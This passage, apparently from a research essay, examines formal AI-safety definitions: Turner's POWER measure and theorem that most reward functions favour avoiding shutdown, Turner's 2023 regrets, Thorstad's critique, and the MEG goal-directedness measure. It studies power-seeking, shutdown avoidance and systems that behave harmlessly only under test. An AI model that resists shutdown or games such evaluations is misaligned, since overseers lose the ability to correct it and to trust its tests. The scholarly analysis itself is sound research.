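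Guo also says that an impossibility result in AI would weaken the thesis if its only practical lesson were to "avoid this problem entirely". Guo knew of no such result in the four areas the work covers. Arrhenius's theorem about populations, which is outside those areas, may be one. Eckersley did draw a rule from such theorems, that an AI system's objective should be uncertain, but the conflict returns when the system has to act.

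The word "every" is also hard to reconcile with Guo's own definition. Guo cites Arrow's theorem as a precedent because it shows designers which conditions they can trade against each other. This is useful, but the theorem doesn't state how much worse a voting rule becomes when it violates a condition, so it fails the second of Guo's three conditions.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner's definition of power is a good test of these standards because he later came to regret the work. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals:

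POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the state, γ is the discount factor and *R* is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s* under *R*, and E is the average over draws of *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

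Turner explained the idea informally in an essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In one example, an agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Whichever of the three it chooses lasts forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that has chosen candy has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that has waited can still choose the better of two endings, so its POWER is 2/3. At the start, an agent can choose the best of all three, so its POWER is close to 3/4 if it cares mostly about the distant future.

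The main theorems concern what agents do. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, candy is the best choice only if it has a higher reward than both chocolate and the hug. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate in any reward function that favours candy makes waiting the best choice. Each one therefore has a partner that favours waiting, while some reward functions that favour waiting, such as those where the hug is best, have no partner. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour waiting.

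Turner and colleagues generalise this argument to any environment in which one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and more. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on gives access to many others. So under most reward functions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

"Most" here means most of the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to different states, with each way counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers don't assign rewards by shuffling them. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Even then, the optimal action may not be the one that leads to more POWER. The essay describes a small environment in which about 91% of reward functions drawn from a skewed distribution favour going to a dead end.

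Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't establish what arguments for an AI catastrophe need. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that many AI systems will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

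### Turner's regrets

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his essay saying that he still considered it beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but also "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of the role of reward in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions.

The essay treats reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise. Turner later came to see reward as a signal that strengthens whatever produced the agent's behaviour during training. An agent trained with reward may end up pursuing something else. Thorstad describes an agent that other researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Knowing the optimal policy for opening chests wouldn't have helped predict this.

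The note directs readers to another of his essays instead, *Reward is not the optimization target*. It also mentions a follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. The paper shows that the same tendencies arise in many ways of making decisions, including some far from optimal. The result depends on the decision-maker being "retargetable", meaning that changing its reward function or some other setting can redirect its choices.

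POWER does well by Carnap's standard. It is exact, fairly simple, close to one ordinary meaning of "power" and fruitful enough to support several theorems. But none of Carnap's requirements would have revealed the problem Turner regretted, which was the assumption connecting the theorems to trained systems.

The definition itself does less well under Wentworth's standard. Suppose someone chooses a distribution in which candy always has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. An agent stuck with candy then has the maximum POWER of 1, although it has no choices. A penalty on an agent's own POWER would also have the same loophole as attainable utility preservation, because the agent could build a second machine that ignores its orders.

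The shutdown theorem doesn't meet Guo's conditions either. It establishes that most reward functions give an agent reason to stay on, but not how much the agent would give up to do so.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that the system is pursuing a particular utility function *U*, compared with guessing at random:

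MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log *p*(*a*) − log(1/*n*))].

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does. At each decision, *n* is the number of available actions, *a* is the action the system takes and *p*(*a*) is the predicted probability of that action. For a single decision, *p*(*a*) is proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the expected utility of the action. If β is 0, the prediction is random behaviour. As β grows, the prediction approaches perfect pursuit of *U*, and if β is negative, it favours actions with low expected utility. The formula predicts the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum.

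In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either one. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. The table adds some other mice and a second possible goal.

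| How the mouse moves | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they consider important:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score.
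- The score is never negative. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum if the system always does the one thing that is best (or worst) for the goal.
- The score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the goal.

The first property covers negative numbers, which turn a goal into its opposite, so the mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

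The three properties don't determine the measure. A cruder measure that gives the maximum score to perfect pursuit or perfect avoidance of a goal, and zero to everything else, also has all three. But it can't distinguish a mouse that finds the cheese 99% of the time from one that moves at random, so the list needs a further requirement about imperfect agents. MEG's formula handles such agents sensibly, but the list doesn't require this.

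A fourth result is that if an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the distant one. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for the distant outcome to find evidence of goal-directedness.

### What the measure misses

In experiments on a small grid with a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal became easier, even though the agent still acted optimally. In a simpler case, an agent always picks a door that hides a prize. MEG is ln 4 (about 1.39) if one of four doors hides a prize, but only ln(4/3) (about 0.29) if three do, because the best prediction then gives each of those three a probability of 1/3. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, and MEG measures the strength of that evidence, not how much the agent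 wants something.

The result also depends on which goals the researchers consider. The mouse that always goes left looks aimless if they consider only the goal of reaching the cheese. At the other extreme, any predictable system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

This makes MEG unsafe as a target for optimisation. If developers trained systems to have low scores for a list of worrying goals, they might favour systems whose goals were missing from the list. A breaker at the Alignment Research Center could also object to using MEG as a safety test, because it depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system, and a system that behaves harmlessly in tests could pursue a different goal elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can have very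 different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that examining a system's internals might eventually avoid this problem.

Later work has relied more on the idea of measuring goal-directedness than on this formula. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites measures of this kind as evidence that researchers can define goal-directedness formally. But Clark points out that a high score shows only that a system behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, not that the function is the system's own. To treat the system as maximising expected utility in general, Clark needs further assumptions, such as complete preferences, which Thornley's agents would lack.

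In 2025, Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind MEG, and his colleagues took a different approach to language models. They measured how well a model performed the parts of a task, used those results to calculate how well it should do on the whole task, and compared this with its actual performance. Their method measures whether a model makes full use of its abilities, so nobody has to guess the model's goal.

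### Questions for a reviewer or funder

Reviewers can put three questions to someone who submits a list of requirements or an impossibility theorem.

1. *Does a trivial satisfier exist?* Good candidates to try are a constant, a rule that ignores its input and a rule that treats every imperfect case alike. A constant penalty exposed the gap in Turner's list for impact measures, and the all-or-nothing measure above does the same for MEG's three properties. The authors should then add a requirement that excludes the useless rule.
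2. *Which assumption carries the proof?* The authors can answer by dropping each assumption in turn and showing what becomes possible. For Turner's theorems, the crucial step is to count every reassignment of the rewards equally. Reviewers should also check assumptions about the setting, such as what kind of object the theorem covers, since these may have created the conflict.
3. *Would anyone give that assumption up?* If a competent designer would do so at little cost, the theorem points to a solution. Nayebi's impossibility result relies on an agent that can rewire its own reward, which most designers would gladly prevent. If everyone who understands the assumption wants to keep it, as many people do with Arrhenius's conditions, the conflict is more serious.

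A proposed measure calls for different questions.

1. *What does it say about cases it was not designed for?* Reviewers should choose these cases themselves, because authors tend to present examples that suit their formula. Reversing the goal, adding a person or making the task very easy takes only a few minutes. Adding a person to Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, for example, reveals that every birth counts as a loss.
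2. *Can anyone compute it?* The answer should cover the information required as well as the computing time. To calculate POWER, researchers need the best possible policy for each reward function they sample. For MEG, they have to be able to run other policies in the system's environment, so records of its past behaviour are not enough. They should also know which way an approximation errs. When researchers use a neural network to search for the system's goal, they may miss the best match and so underestimate MEG. A low result therefore doesn't show that a system has no goals.
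3. *What result would make its author abandon it?* A useful answer names something that could actually happen. Turner could have said in 2019 that he would lose confidence in the practical value of his theorems if trained agents turned out not to pursue reward. A funder could then have paid for an experiment on that question before paying for more theorems. For MEG, a suitable experiment would be to train some systems to pursue a hidden goal and others not to, and see whether researchers who don't know which are which can tell them apart by their scores.
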